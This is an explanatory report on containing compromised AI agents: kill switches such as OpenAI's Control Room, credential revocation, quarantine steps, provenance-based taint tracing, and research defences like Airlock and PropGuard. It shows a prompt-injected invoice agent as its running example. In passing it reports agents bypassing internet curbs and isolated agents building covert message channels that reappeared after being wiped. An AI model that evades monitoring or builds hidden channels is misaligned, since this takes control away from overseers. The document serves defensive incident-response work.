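OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research code is a poor place for a critical safeguard. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that research workloads are decentralised and change frequently, whereas the inference layer has fewer, more uniform code paths. If every job had its own stop function, OpenAI would have to keep many versions working. An agent might also be able to interfere with the stop function in its own job, since agents can often edit files and run commands there. Reaching a check in the engine would be harder, provided OpenAI keeps the two environments separate.

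A stop order does not take effect immediately. Engines handle so many requests that OpenAI uses a cache, a temporary store of recent answers, to avoid checking with Control Room each time. If the cache holds a "yes" from one second before the stop order, an engine can keep producing output until that answer expires. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company's figure of at most 35 seconds between the order and the point where no further progress is possible. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

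Jobs that use many engines may often take close to the maximum time to stop. Suppose, for simplicity, that each engine stores its own answer for 35 seconds and that the stop order arrives at a random moment. A job using one engine would continue for 17.5 seconds on average. If a job used *n* engines that stored their answers at independent moments, the last one would stop after an average of 35*n*/(*n* + 1) seconds, or about 32 seconds for ten engines.

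Control Room fails closed, meaning that it blocks requests when it breaks, so an agent or attacker cannot free a stopped job by crashing the service. But a fault in Control Room can also halt healthy research, and an attacker might crash it for that purpose. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, says that failing closed already applied to research on frontier models, the most capable ones, and would extend to other research within days.

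Even when it works as designed, Control Room stops only model output. A program that the agent has already started can keep running, a tool can finish a call it has already received, and copied credentials still work. It also covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. Raj reports that the infrastructure serving outside users is more centralised and has its own way to take models down. According to The Insider, OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room.

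The 35 seconds start only when the stop order arrives. In September, before the announcement, an OpenAI training run failed to stop automatically. It continued for about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often the company has used it and how many stops followed false alarms.

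### Controls at the gateway, the permission layer and the network

Most companies that use agents don't run their own inference engines, so they have to check agents' actions somewhere else. Few block agents automatically. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. When an agent stepped outside its job, 11% said they automatically blocked it, 38% waited for a person to approve the action, and 24% only logged it.

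The Indian Express lists CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that have developed kill switches. Products called kill switches can stop different things, depending on where they intervene, so a buyer should ask which channels stay open after someone presses the switch.

Like Control Room, a model gateway such as MuleSoft's refuses a quarantined agent's requests to its model. Control Room's check is in the engine, so it covers every request to that engine, but a gateway can block only the traffic that passes through it. If Reader's harness also holds a key to the model provider, it can bypass the gateway and send requests directly, so the company should keep that key only in the gateway. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, and a forgotten key is easy to find. Blocking the model also doesn't revoke Reader's credentials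 or stop its scheduled jobs and running programs.

A permission layer checks tool calls instead. Cerbos' *The kill switch that never got pressed* describes the company's own approach, which gives an agent authority for one task and checks that authority at every call. If the operator withdraws it at any point in the task, the next call fails. The operator can also disable one tool for every agent, for example after someone reports a flaw in it.

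The permission layer can restrict an agent more selectively than a model gateway can, such as by blocking Payments' transfers but not its access to the ledger. However, the model keeps running, and the agent can still use any file, message queue or memory that the permission layer does not protect. The layer also does not stop a thief from using Payments' token directly with the bank, unless the bank enforces the same decision.

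Network controls do not depend on the harness, so they are useful when the harness may also be compromised. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of approved destinations where possible, with any necessary traffic going through a monitored gateway. In a quarantine, the operator has to block access to the approved destinations too, because the agent could still do harm through them. Network controls leave local files and programs available, along with anything the agent has set up on other machines. A company whose agent runs on a vendor's servers may have no machine of its own to isolate, and would then need the vendor's help or one of the other controls.

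Which control to apply first depends on the agent. The payments agent does its harm through one tool, so blocking that tool at the permission layer can stop the next transfer. For a coding agent that can write and launch its own programs, cutting network access matters more, because those programs may run without the model or the harness.

### Cancelling credentials

Deleting a credential from Reader's harness does not cancel it, so a stolen copy would still work. How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on how the receiving service checks credentials.

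Some services look up a credential on every request, so cancellation takes effect at the next one, apart from any caching delay. Other services accept self-contained tokens, which carry an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, so it may keep accepting a token after the issuer has cancelled it. If Reader receives a one-hour token at 9.30 and the company cancels its access at 9.50, Reader can't get another token, but the old one may still work until 10.30.

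Two measures can end that access sooner. The receiving service can check each request against a list of rejected tokens. The issuer can also replace its signing key, which invalidates every token signed with the old key once services stop accepting that key. This includes the tokens of healthy agents, so replacing the key may cause a wide outage.

If tokens expire after five minutes, a compromised agent has at most five minutes of access after its last renewal. However, agents need to renew short-lived tokens more often and will stop sooner if the issuer has an outage. TechRadar recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential with limited permissions, which the company can revoke separately. The operator may also need to close existing sessions, because some services check a credential only when a connection opens.

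Keys with no expiry date work until someone cancels them, and sometimes only an outside issuer can. If the bank issued Payments' key, the company needs access to the bank's control panel or a contact at the bank who can cancel it quickly.

Companies are often slow to cancel keys even when they know about a leak. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, and the figure isn't specific to AI agents. But the same difficulty applies to agents, because an operator who doesn't know what else relies on a key can't predict what cancelling it will break.

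Shared credentials increase that damage and give an intruder access to more systems. SC Media's *Think of identity dark matter as a containment challenge*, a vendor's commentary, cites Hugging Face's account of the July break-in, in which one shared credential gave an intruding agent administrator access to several computer clusters. It also describes an agent that summarises invoices through an account that can change payment details. If Reader had such an account, it would have been far more dangerous than its job suggests.

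When the evidence is weak, suspending Reader's account is usually better than cancelling its keys, because the company can restore the account if the suspicion proves wrong. But if someone may have copied a key, the company should cancel it and issue a new one, since restoring the account could also restore the thief's access.

### Why isolating one machine may not be enough

Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop doubted that isolating one host would contain an agent. The workshop drew more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting document, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November.

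The participants' conclusion is a judgement by people who work on the problem, and it doesn't show how often host isolation fails. It could fail if, for example, Reader has asked an online service to convert new attachments every hour and a sub-agent on a second machine files the results. The service and the sub-agent can both continue with their own credentials after the company disconnects Reader's machine.

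The report says that containment by authorisation, credential revocation and more detailed monitoring all need more work. All three require the company to know what the agent can use. ExecutiveGov says the report stresses detailed records of deployed agents, their identities, the infrastructure they run on and the outside parties they depend on. Without such records, the company would have to discover Reader's online service and sub-agent during the incident.

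Outside companies may also control the logs and the means of repair. Participants therefore called for contracts that provide for incident notices, audit rights, access to evidence and clear lines of communication. A contract can specify who has to act, though it can't make a bank cancel a key instantly.

According to MeriTalk, participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy with planned responses to particular situations, supported by automatic enforcement. For quarantine, this means preparing and testing the sequence for cutting off an agent's access in advance.

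### An ordered quarantine of Reader

Suppose the shared memory's log shows that Reader wrote the false account number. Reader runs on the company's own server and has one token for the invoice mailbox and another for the shared memory. It checks for mail every five minutes and sometimes starts a sub-agent to read a long attachment. The company needs to stop Reader quickly and keep the evidence.

It can do both by freezing Reader's process instead of ending it. A frozen process keeps its contents while the machine stays on, so a full copy can wait until the company has made the urgent cuts. A suitable order would be:

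1. Check that records of Reader's tool calls are going to a log it cannot edit, then hold any new calls at the permission layer. Holding a call is safer than refusing it, because an error message might lead Reader to try another route.
2. Note the time and Reader's current task, then freeze the harness. Disable automatic restart and block Reader at the model gateway, in case another copy of the harness starts.
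3. List the machine's running programs and open connections, then cut its network access. Leave only a separate connection that investigators control.
4. Record each token's identifier, permissions, recent uses and other users. Then suspend Reader's accounts, close their sessions and have the receiving services reject any tokens that are still valid.
5. Save the settings of the five-minute job and a list of sub-agents, then suspend the job. Apply the earlier steps to each sub-agent, including any on other machines.
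6. Copy the messages waiting to leave or reach Reader, then stop delivery in both directions. Keep unread invoices in a queue so that a replacement can process them later.
7. Save the shared memory together with the record of who wrote each entry, then remove any remaining permission for Reader to read or write there.
8. Copy the frozen process and the disk before anyone restarts the machine or switches it off. The copy should include the model's input, unfinished tool calls and unsaved notes, along with the exact versions of the model and harness.

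While Reader is still causing harm, the company should not delay a cut to collect records. If listing the open connections takes more than a few seconds, for instance, it should cut the network first and accept losing that information. With two responders, one can suspend the accounts while the other works on the server.

Published advice differs on where to start. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor's blog post, recommends revoking tokens first, then freezing the software that coordinates the agents, cutting outgoing network traffic and making the memory store read-only. Starting with the tokens is right if a log shows somebody using one from an unfamiliar place, because freezing Reader would not stop someone who had stolen a token. Here the evidence points to Reader's own actions, so freezing it first stops the likely source and preserves its state. If the company revoked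 the tokens while Reader was still running, logins would fail and the harness might retry or discard the task.

Securight's *Incident Response for Agents*, an unsigned playbook, also advises temporarily freezing the permissions of other agents that share credentials with the suspect. If Records used the same memory token as Reader, step 4 would interrupt Records too. After checking Records, the company could issue it a separate token without restoring Reader's access.

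The copies matter because giving Reader the same invoice again may not reproduce its mistake. ExecutiveGov reports the workshop's concern that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. The National Law Review adds rejected actions and tool calls to the evidence that the official practices say to preserve, and these could show what Reader was attempting when the company stopped it. The copies will also contain suppliers' bank details, so the company should restrict who can open them. MeriTalk describes the same tension between preserving prompts and tool records and protecting the sensitive information in them.

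After making the cuts, the company should test them from outside Reader's machine. It can try the old tokens to confirm that the mailbox and memory store reject them. It should also search those services' own logs for activity under Reader's name since the cuts. If the mailbox shows another successful login five minutes later, the scheduled job may still be running somewhere, and the company has not yet fully quarantined Reader.

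## Containing what the agent has already passed to others

Even with Reader in quarantine, the next transfer to the false account can still go out, because Planner and Payments have already acted on the number that Reader filed. The company could stop every agent, but that would also delay payments unrelated to the invoice. To stop only the work based on the false number, the company has to know which agents read it, when they read it and what they did next.

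### Tracing tainted work

A provenance graph is a record of how information moved through a system. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a defence for multi-agent systems, the nodes are tasks, messages, tool events and agents' states. An arrow from one node to another means the first could have influenced the second.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, use such a graph to contain faults after an alert. Their arrows cover data that one task read from another, sessions in which an agent carries its memory from one task to the next, and authority that a parent task gave to a child. Taint spreads along the data and session arrows by one rule. An item *v* is tainted if the alert names it as an origin, or if it took in some item *u* after *u* had become tainted:

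taint(*v*) ⇔ *v* ∈ *X*₀, or there is an arrow *u* → *v* with taint(*u*) and *t*taint(*u*) ≤ *t*use(*u* → *v*).

Here *X*₀ is the set of origins, *t*taint(*u*) is the time when *u* became tainted, and *t*use(*u* → *v*) is the time when *v* used it. Suppose the company names Reader's false entry as the origin:

| Time | Event | Tainted? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.05 | Planner reads the shared memory and assigns a payment to another supplier | No, because the false number isn't there yet |
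| 9.15 | Reader files the false account number | Yes, as the origin |
| 9.25 | Planner reads the number and assigns the £48,000 payment | Yes |
| 9.30 | Planner assigns the office rent in the same session | Yes, through the session |
| 9.35 | Payments reads the £48,000 task | Yes |
| 9.38 | Payments books a second transfer to the same account for noon | Yes |
| 9.40 | Payments tries to send the £48,000, and the bank holds it | Yes |
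| 9.45 | Records reads the payment task and updates the ledger | Yes |

Without the time condition, the 9.05 payment would count as tainted too, since it came from the same memory and agent. The rent payment is a false alarm, since the false number probably had no effect on it. It still counts as tainted because Planner had the number in its input when it assigned the rent, and the graph can't show what the model did with it.

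That uncertainty is the main weakness of taint tracing for agents. Ordinary software can label a piece of data and copy the label at every step. *PACE* (2026) explains that this fails for agents because they pass data through opaque steps. A model may read ten documents and write a new sentence that carries none of their labels. PACE instead compares the values in each tool call with a map of where current values came from. That should work for an account number, which agents copy exactly, but it could miss advice that an agent has reworded. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance methods, says that tracking taint by meaning requires following influence through summaries and paraphrases.

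As a precaution, Zhan and colleagues' software treats a task as having used every input it received, unless the task declares which ones it used. When the researchers watched three coding agents revise a document, three writes based on outdated text left 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board tainted. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which describes how to repair agents after memory faults, warns that missing dependencies in the record leave contamination untraced, while false ones make the operator throw away good work.

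Investigators also need to be able to link the records, because an alert alone may not show what caused an action. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes signed messages, which let investigators confirm that nobody altered a message on its way through several agents. But a signature can't show that the content is true, so Reader's false entry would still have a valid one.

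### Finding and repairing infected agents

Many systems keep no provenance graph, so researchers have tried to detect compromised agents from their messages. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs a detector after each round of messages. The detector represents agents as nodes and their messages as links, and converts the text of both into numbers. A graph neural network, a model that combines information about each node with information about its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker. G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so in the next round those agents can receive messages but not send them.

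In the tests, groups of agents answered quiz questions or used tools while a few of them spread false information. Wang and colleagues measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious output. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents under a tool attack, G-Safeguard reduced that share after three rounds from 36.5% to 3.0%. On commonsense questions, the share fell from 45.9% to 27.5%, close to the 29.1% at the start. A detector trained on groups of eight agents reduced the share from 50.8% to 11.5% in a group of 65.

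The method did not always help. When agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, a larger share of them were compromised with G-Safeguard than without it in all four arrangements tested. In the star arrangement, the share rose from 16.7% to 25.0%. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. In the invoice example, G-Safeguard would cut Reader's links, but Planner could still use the false number.

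*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats infected agents separately from attackers. An infected agent is one that nobody attacked directly and that started with a correct answer, but switched to the attacker's answer because of what other agents told it. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence dealt only with attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents.

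INFA-Guard's detector uses changes in each agent's replies between rounds to estimate the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. Because an infection must have a source, if an agent appears infected but none of its neighbours seems suspicious, the software either clears the agent or rechecks the neighbours. It then replaces each attacker with a copy of the healthy agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, and uses a language model to remove malicious content from the infected agents' replies.

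With GPT-4o-mini agents in a random arrangement, INFA-Guard left 2.1% of agents compromised under tool attacks, compared with 13.1% for G-Safeguard and 67.5% with no defence. Under memory attacks the figures were 6.1%, 18.0% and 38.3%. On tool attacks against Qwen3 agents, an older defence called AgentSafe left 0.3% compromised and INFA-Guard left 3.7%. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every scenario.

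Replacing an attacker with a copy of a healthy agent suits a group where every agent answers the same question. The invoice company would instead need a clean copy of Reader, because putting a copy of Payments in Reader's place would give bank credentials to an agent that opens strangers' attachments.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, go back to the source of the infection and redo the work that followed. Their graph has a separate node for each agent in each round, so it can show when an agent changed. The defence has four steps:

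1. A quick scorer reads only the agents' replies and picks the three most suspicious nodes.
2. A small language model starts from those nodes and explores their neighbours, with access to messages, memories and tool results. Yan and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to include the harmful nodes and stop before it collects too many healthy ones.
3. A second model decides which of the collected nodes are harmful. Any harmful node with no harmful node before it counts as a source.
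4. The software repairs each source, for instance by cleaning its memory or fetching a tool result again. Every agent downstream then repeats its work in the original order with the corrected input.

Yan and colleagues compared the three defences on GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives the percentage of compromised agents in a random arrangement:

| Defence | Commonsense questions | Knowledge questions | Maths questions | Tool attack | Memory attack |
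|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 44.3 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 45.7 |
| G-Safeguard | 27.3 | 18.7 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| INFA-Guard | 28.7 | 17.7 | 21.7 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| PropGuard | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.7 |

PropGuard also had the lowest rate in the chain, tree and star arrangements. Repairing the source worked better than cutting links. When Yan and colleagues replaced the repair step with cutting links, the rate under tool attacks rose from 7.3% to 10.3%, and the share of tasks in which most agents resisted the attack fell from 96.7% to 86.7%. The exploration step can also correct the scorer's mistakes. In one memory attack, none of the three agents the scorer flagged was an attacker, but the exploring model still found every attacker and wrongly flagged only one agent.

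The size of these advantages is uncertain. Yan and colleagues say they followed INFA-Guard's procedure, but they measured INFA-Guard at 17.7% on tool attacks, while Zhou and colleagues had reported 2.1% for the same model and type of arrangement. Each team ranked its own system first, so an independent comparison would be more useful than either ranking.

All three defences have a more basic limit for a company like the one in the example, because the harm in the tests was a bad reply, which the software could discard and regenerate. Payments can't redo its morning's work that way, because the bank would receive some transfers twice. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* notes that replaying tools with outside effects requires a way to reset or compensate for those effects. The company has to stop a tainted payment before it is made.

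### How Airlock stops tainted work

Airlock, the system Zhan and colleagues describe, acts after something else has raised the alert. It runs on software that puts a local supervisor on every machine. Agents hold no device credentials, so each message, result and outside action has to go through the supervisor, which checks permissions and writes the event to an ordered log. A central controller combines the logs into the provenance graph.

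The supervisors also provide holds and revocations for containment. A *hold* is reversible and can apply to a task, its outgoing actions, or a single message or scheduled action. A *revocation* permanently removes a permission or credential. Just before any outside action, the supervisor checks again whether a hold or revocation forbids it.

Airlock has two modes. In full quarantine, the default, the controller traces the taint forward from the alert. It pauses each tainted task as soon as it finds it, revokes the task's permission to act on the outside world, and holds everything the task has produced. This requires no calculation beyond the tracing, but it also stops any healthy work that a tainted agent was doing.

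The second mode searches for a set of switches that separates the tainted work from the actions the operator wants to protect while interrupting as little healthy work as possible. Each switch has an estimate of how much healthy work it would interrupt, and the mode looks for the set with the lowest total. Mathematicians call this set a *minimum cut*.

A switch counts only if it can act in time. Airlock gives it credit for blocking an action when

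*t* + *β* + *L* < *d*,

where *t* is the time now, *β* is a planning allowance of 50 milliseconds, *L* is the delay before the switch takes effect (400 milliseconds by default), and *d* is the earliest time the action could happen. A slow switch may therefore count against an action due at noon but not against one due in a few seconds.

Finding a minimum cut can be hard when one switch affects several agents, as when they share a credential. Zhan and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The problem becomes easy when each agent's switches are nested, so that pausing a task blocks everything that revoking its permission would. A standard algorithm then finds the answer in about 0.03 milliseconds.

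The agents keep working while the controller calculates, so Planner might hand out another tainted task before the cut is in place. Airlock therefore labels everything on the tainted side so that the supervisors also hold any new action from there. If time is short, it adds temporary holds around all the tainted work. It waits until every machine has confirmed its switches and the controller has read each log up to that confirmation before releasing the holds that the cut doesn't need. Zhan and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions are correct, no tainted protected action can occur after that point. One could still occur between the alert and that point, an interval with a median of 0.18 seconds in their main trials.

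### A minimum cut in the invoice example

At 9.50 the company identifies Reader's false entry. The bank is holding the £48,000, but Payments has another tainted task and could send that transfer in 20 seconds. The transfer it booked at 9.38 will go out at noon. The company wants to protect the bank account, and it has these switches, with invented costs in hours of delayed healthy work:

| Switch | What it stops | Time to take effect | Cost |
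|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Planner | New tasks for Payments | 1 second | 6 hours |
| Pause Payments | New transfers | 1 second | 5 hours |
| Block transfers at the permission layer | New transfers | 1 second | 3 hours |
| Pause Records | New ledger entries | 1 second | 2 hours |
| Ask the bank to refuse accounts the company has never paid | New transfers to the false account, and the noon transfer | 2 minutes | 1 hour |
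| Ask the bank to cancel the noon booking | The noon transfer | 2 minutes | None |

Having the bank refuse unfamiliar accounts would stop only the noon transfer, because the bank needs two minutes to act and Payments needs only 20 seconds. If timing did not matter, this would be the option that loses the least time, since it would block both transfers with a loss of one hour.

The company therefore needs a faster way to stop the first transfer. Pausing Planner would not help, because Payments already has the task. Pausing Payments would work but would lose five hours, while blocking its transfers would lose three. Cancelling the noon booking loses no time, and the bank has more than two hours to do it. The minimum cut is to block transfers and cancel the booking, which loses three hours in total. Blocking transfers also keeps any further tainted tasks from Planner from reaching the bank,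 since they would have to go through Payments.

Full quarantine would pause Planner, Payments and Records, cancel the booking and lose 13 hours. The cut saves 10 of those hours by letting the three agents keep working, but they still use the false number. Records may enter more false payments in the ledger, because the company protected only the bank account. If the company had also protected the ledger, the cut would have to stop Records from writing there. The safety of the cut therefore depends on whether the company has listed everything that needs protection.

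### The smart-home test

Zhan and colleagues tested the same choice in a simulated smart home service. An assistant answers users' questions and controls a desk lamp, following a schedule from a planning agent. A separate automation agent operates two other devices and never reads the schedule. The researchers corrupted one schedule entry and raised the alert either before the assistant had read it or 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By the late alert, 15 of the 81 tasks were typically tainted and seven wrong lamp commands had gone through. Thirteen more wrong commands could still be prevented, but almost none had been created yet, so cancelling queued commands would not have stopped them.

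The table gives averages over five runs, with the early alert first and the late alert second. Only the lamp commands and the automation agent's commands counted as actions to protect, which excludes wrong answers to users.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Automation commands kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 20 / 13 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
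| Reject the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 0 / 33 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the planner's links, as G-Safeguard does | 17 / 11 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 / 0 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 / 0 | 35.6 / 32.6 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

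With an early alert, simply rejecting the schedule worked best, stopping every wrong command and keeping all 45 answers correct. Both Airlock modes averaged only nine correct answers because, in four of five runs, each failed to block the schedule before the assistant read it. With a late alert, rejecting the schedule had no effect because the assistant already had the bad entry in its memory.

After the late alert, full quarantine did no better than stopping the planner's team. Both stopped the wrong commands, kept the assistant from answering and left the automation agent alone. The minimum cut let the assistant keep answering, but nearly all its answers were wrong. Whether that is better than no answers depends on what users ask. In a simulation of the early alert where tainted answers were given no value, the cut blocked the schedule in all 120 paired runs and no user got a wrong answer.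 When tainted answers counted as useful work, users got 13,556 wrong answers.

The minimum cut looked better in a second trial, in which language models prepared three real meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. Zhan and colleagues scored 161 runs with six model set-ups, including GPT 6.1, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. In every run with a corrupted booking, the model that read it accepted it. Without containment, this led to wrong lamp commands and room announcements. Neither Airlock mode let any through after the alert. When the corruption began with the main planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, whereas the minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly. Only one question in this trial concerned the corrupted booking, so most of the assistant's information was still correct.

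### Larger trials and failed predictions

The main trial consisted of 54 runs of scripted workflows, each with seven agents on three sites. A run was clean if no tainted protected action occurred after the alert. Responses aimed at the source usually failed. Rejecting its output gave 3 clean runs, cutting its links gave 12 and stopping its team gave 15. (Every response received the same correct alert, so this tested G-Safeguard's remedy and not its detector.) Four broader responses were clean in all 54 runs but differed in the median share of threatened healthy work they kept:

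- Stopping every task downstream of the fault kept 38%.
- Blocking all protected actions kept 65%.
- Airlock's full quarantine kept 83%.
- Airlock's minimum cut kept 100%.

The controls that come with popular agent software involve the same trade-off. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, cancelling only the faulty agent left 12 of 42 runs clean, while cancelling everything left all 42 clean but preserved no work. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can return a workflow to an earlier checkpoint and run it again. This left all 18 runs clean and eventually completed most of the healthy work, but it repeated 25 outside actions, which could cause duplicate payments.

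The gap between Airlock's own modes is less certain than it looks from the medians. Over 48 matched runs, the minimum cut kept an average of only 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.185). Its advantage was clear in ten runs where tainted agents constantly started new tasks and took undeclared actions: it kept all the threatened work, while full quarantine kept 54%. But in 1,860 paired simulations with spreading faults, the cut kept 0.76 percentage points less work than full quarantine and was clean 0.91 points more often. Full quarantine also needed fewer than half as many control messages, so it seems a sensible default.

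Zhan and colleagues recorded their predictions in an internal log before each trial, and report the ones that failed:

- They expected the minimum cut to be clean more often than a simpler method, which holds tainted outputs and actions without pausing any agent, when faults spread actively. Both were clean in all 12 of those runs.
- They expected the simpler method to keep at least as much work when faults did not spread. It kept less.
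- They expected the exact calculation to need fewer control operations than a greedy method, which picks one cheap switch after another. The numbers were almost the same, and the greedy method also kept a median of 100% of the work.
- They expected recording each hand-off between agents to take no more than three times as long as A2A does. In some cases it took 12.2 times as long, although whole workflows finished within 8.5% of A2A's time.
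- They expected Airlock to reach its guaranteed state with 63 agents. It did so in none of 22 runs.

In the 63-agent test, the central controller fell up to 116 seconds behind in reading the logs. Airlock released no holds, which was the cautious response, but tainted actions had often happened before the controller detected them, and only one of the 22 runs was clean. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's limit at roughly ten agents on three machines.

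The prediction about timing held only weakly. With an artificial delay of four seconds, a version of the cut that ignored deadlines let a tainted action through in one of 12 runs, and the version with the timing rule let none through. The estimates of lost computing work were also poor. Their correlation with the actual loss was only 0.13, so the "minimum" cut often minimized an inaccurate estimate. Better estimates raised the correlation to 0.7 in a later check. Bad estimates cause more healthy work to be lost, but they don't make the cut less safe.

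### What Airlock assumes

Airlock's guarantee depends on three conditions that a real attack may break. The first is that agents do not deliberately work around the containment. Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may act on bad data, follow injected instructions or exceed their permissions, but will not adapt to evade Airlock. More capable agents may do so. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared software repository. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents built a new message board within two days.

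The second condition is that every message and outside action goes through a supervisor. If Planner and Payments can both write to a folder that no supervisor controls, Planner can pass on the false number without adding an arrow to the graph. Payments will then look healthy, so Airlock will leave it running.

The third is that the alert correctly names the origin. The researchers supplied the origin in the comparison trials, but in practice the first sign of trouble may be a symptom, like the transfer the bank held at 9.40. Zhan and colleagues tested this in 36 runs by reporting only a symptom and letting Airlock trace backwards. The true origin came second on its list of candidates every time, behind the symptom. When Airlock started containment from the top candidate, 27 runs were clean. The other nine involved a corrupted plan that had reached several branches of the workflow, and Airlock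 stopped only one branch. In the invoice example, it would stop Payments but leave Planner free to give the false number to any other agent that could pay. The company can reduce this risk by treating everything upstream of the symptom as tainted until it finds the origin, but this will also stop more healthy work.

### Cleaning tainted memories

Airlock stops outside actions but does not repair what agents have stored. A search for suspicious text is unlikely to find the false account number in the shared memory, because an account number looks normal on its own. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, tested ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 planted entries. Methods were scored on removing the bad entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the bad ones from coming back, and doing nothing or wiping everything scored zero. Detectors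 that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 out of 1, because the planted entries were plausible statements that did not look like an attack. A record of where each entry came from was the most effective tool in the test. The same developers built the format and the benchmark, so the result needs confirmation.

Removing the original entry may not be enough either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on agents that write reusable skills and learn from those already in a library. Researchers planted eight malicious skills and later deleted them. By the fifth round, agents running Qwen3 were still writing and storing skills with the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks, because they were copying their own earlier copies. Agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned to normal immediately. To check that a memory is clean, the company therefore has to look for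 entries derived from the bad one as well as the bad entry itself.

A wider cleanup is likely to lose more good information. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, harness and model. The rate of successful removal was 30.2 percentage points higher than the rate of removal that also preserved the harmless memories the agent needed. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding for messages. Defences that slow the spread of malicious instructions can also make agents worse at working together.

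The invoice company is safest if it holds every tainted entry first and sorts through them afterwards. It can delete the false number immediately and restore the supplier's old one from a record that Reader could not edit. The rent payment is tainted only because Planner assigned it after reading the false number, so someone can check it against the lease and release it the same morning.

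## Redirecting the agent's communications to a monitored sandbox

Freezing Reader stops it from doing more harm, but the company still doesn't know what other instructions were hidden in the invoice. Reader might have gone on to change other suppliers' details or report back to the attacker. The company can find out by running Reader in a monitored sandbox, with imitations of the mailbox, the shared memory and the other agents.

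### From honeypots to moving a live suspect

The technique comes from defences against human intruders and malicious programs. It began with the honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up so they can watch attackers break into it. *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (Provos, 2004) presented Honeyd, which reduced the hardware needed for honeypots by letting one computer imitate machines at thousands of network addresses. Honeyd simulated only the machines' network responses, so an attacker could not take over a whole computer through it. This made it safer to run but limited what defenders could learn.

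A honeypot catches only the attackers who come to it. *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that sends suspicious traffic to the decoy instead. Detectors check each request to a real service and pass unusual ones to a "shadow", a copy of the software that shares the real service's data and has extra checks for attacks. The shadow discards any changes made by an attack and answers harmless requests correctly, so legitimate users notice at most a delay. The extra checks slowed the software by 20% to 50%, but only flagged requests had to go through them. As with the short quarantines for worms, the operator can use more sensitive detectors because false alarms do little harm.

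*Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* explains that a honey-patch transfers an attacker's connection to an isolated decoy in the middle of an attack. The attack seems to continue there, whereas an ordinary patch blocks the attempt to exploit a software flaw, and the attacker learns that the flaw is gone.

All these designs deal with attackers from outside, but *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for containing malware that the researchers ran on their own machines. They studied live malware this way for six years and had to keep it from harming anyone else. A gateway stood between the infected machines and the internet, and a separate containment server determined how the gateway handled each new connection. GQ is the closest of these systems to redirection for AI agents, because the researchers controlled everything the malware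 could reach.

### How to redirect Reader

The company already has Reader's frozen process and a full copy of its state. It can move Reader into the sandbox in seven steps:

1. Put a gateway between the sandbox and everything else, and check that there is no other way out. The gateway has to handle Reader's tool calls and messages as well as its network connections.
2. Keep the frozen original as evidence and prepare a second copy to run. The company can return to the same starting point later and run Reader again under different conditions.
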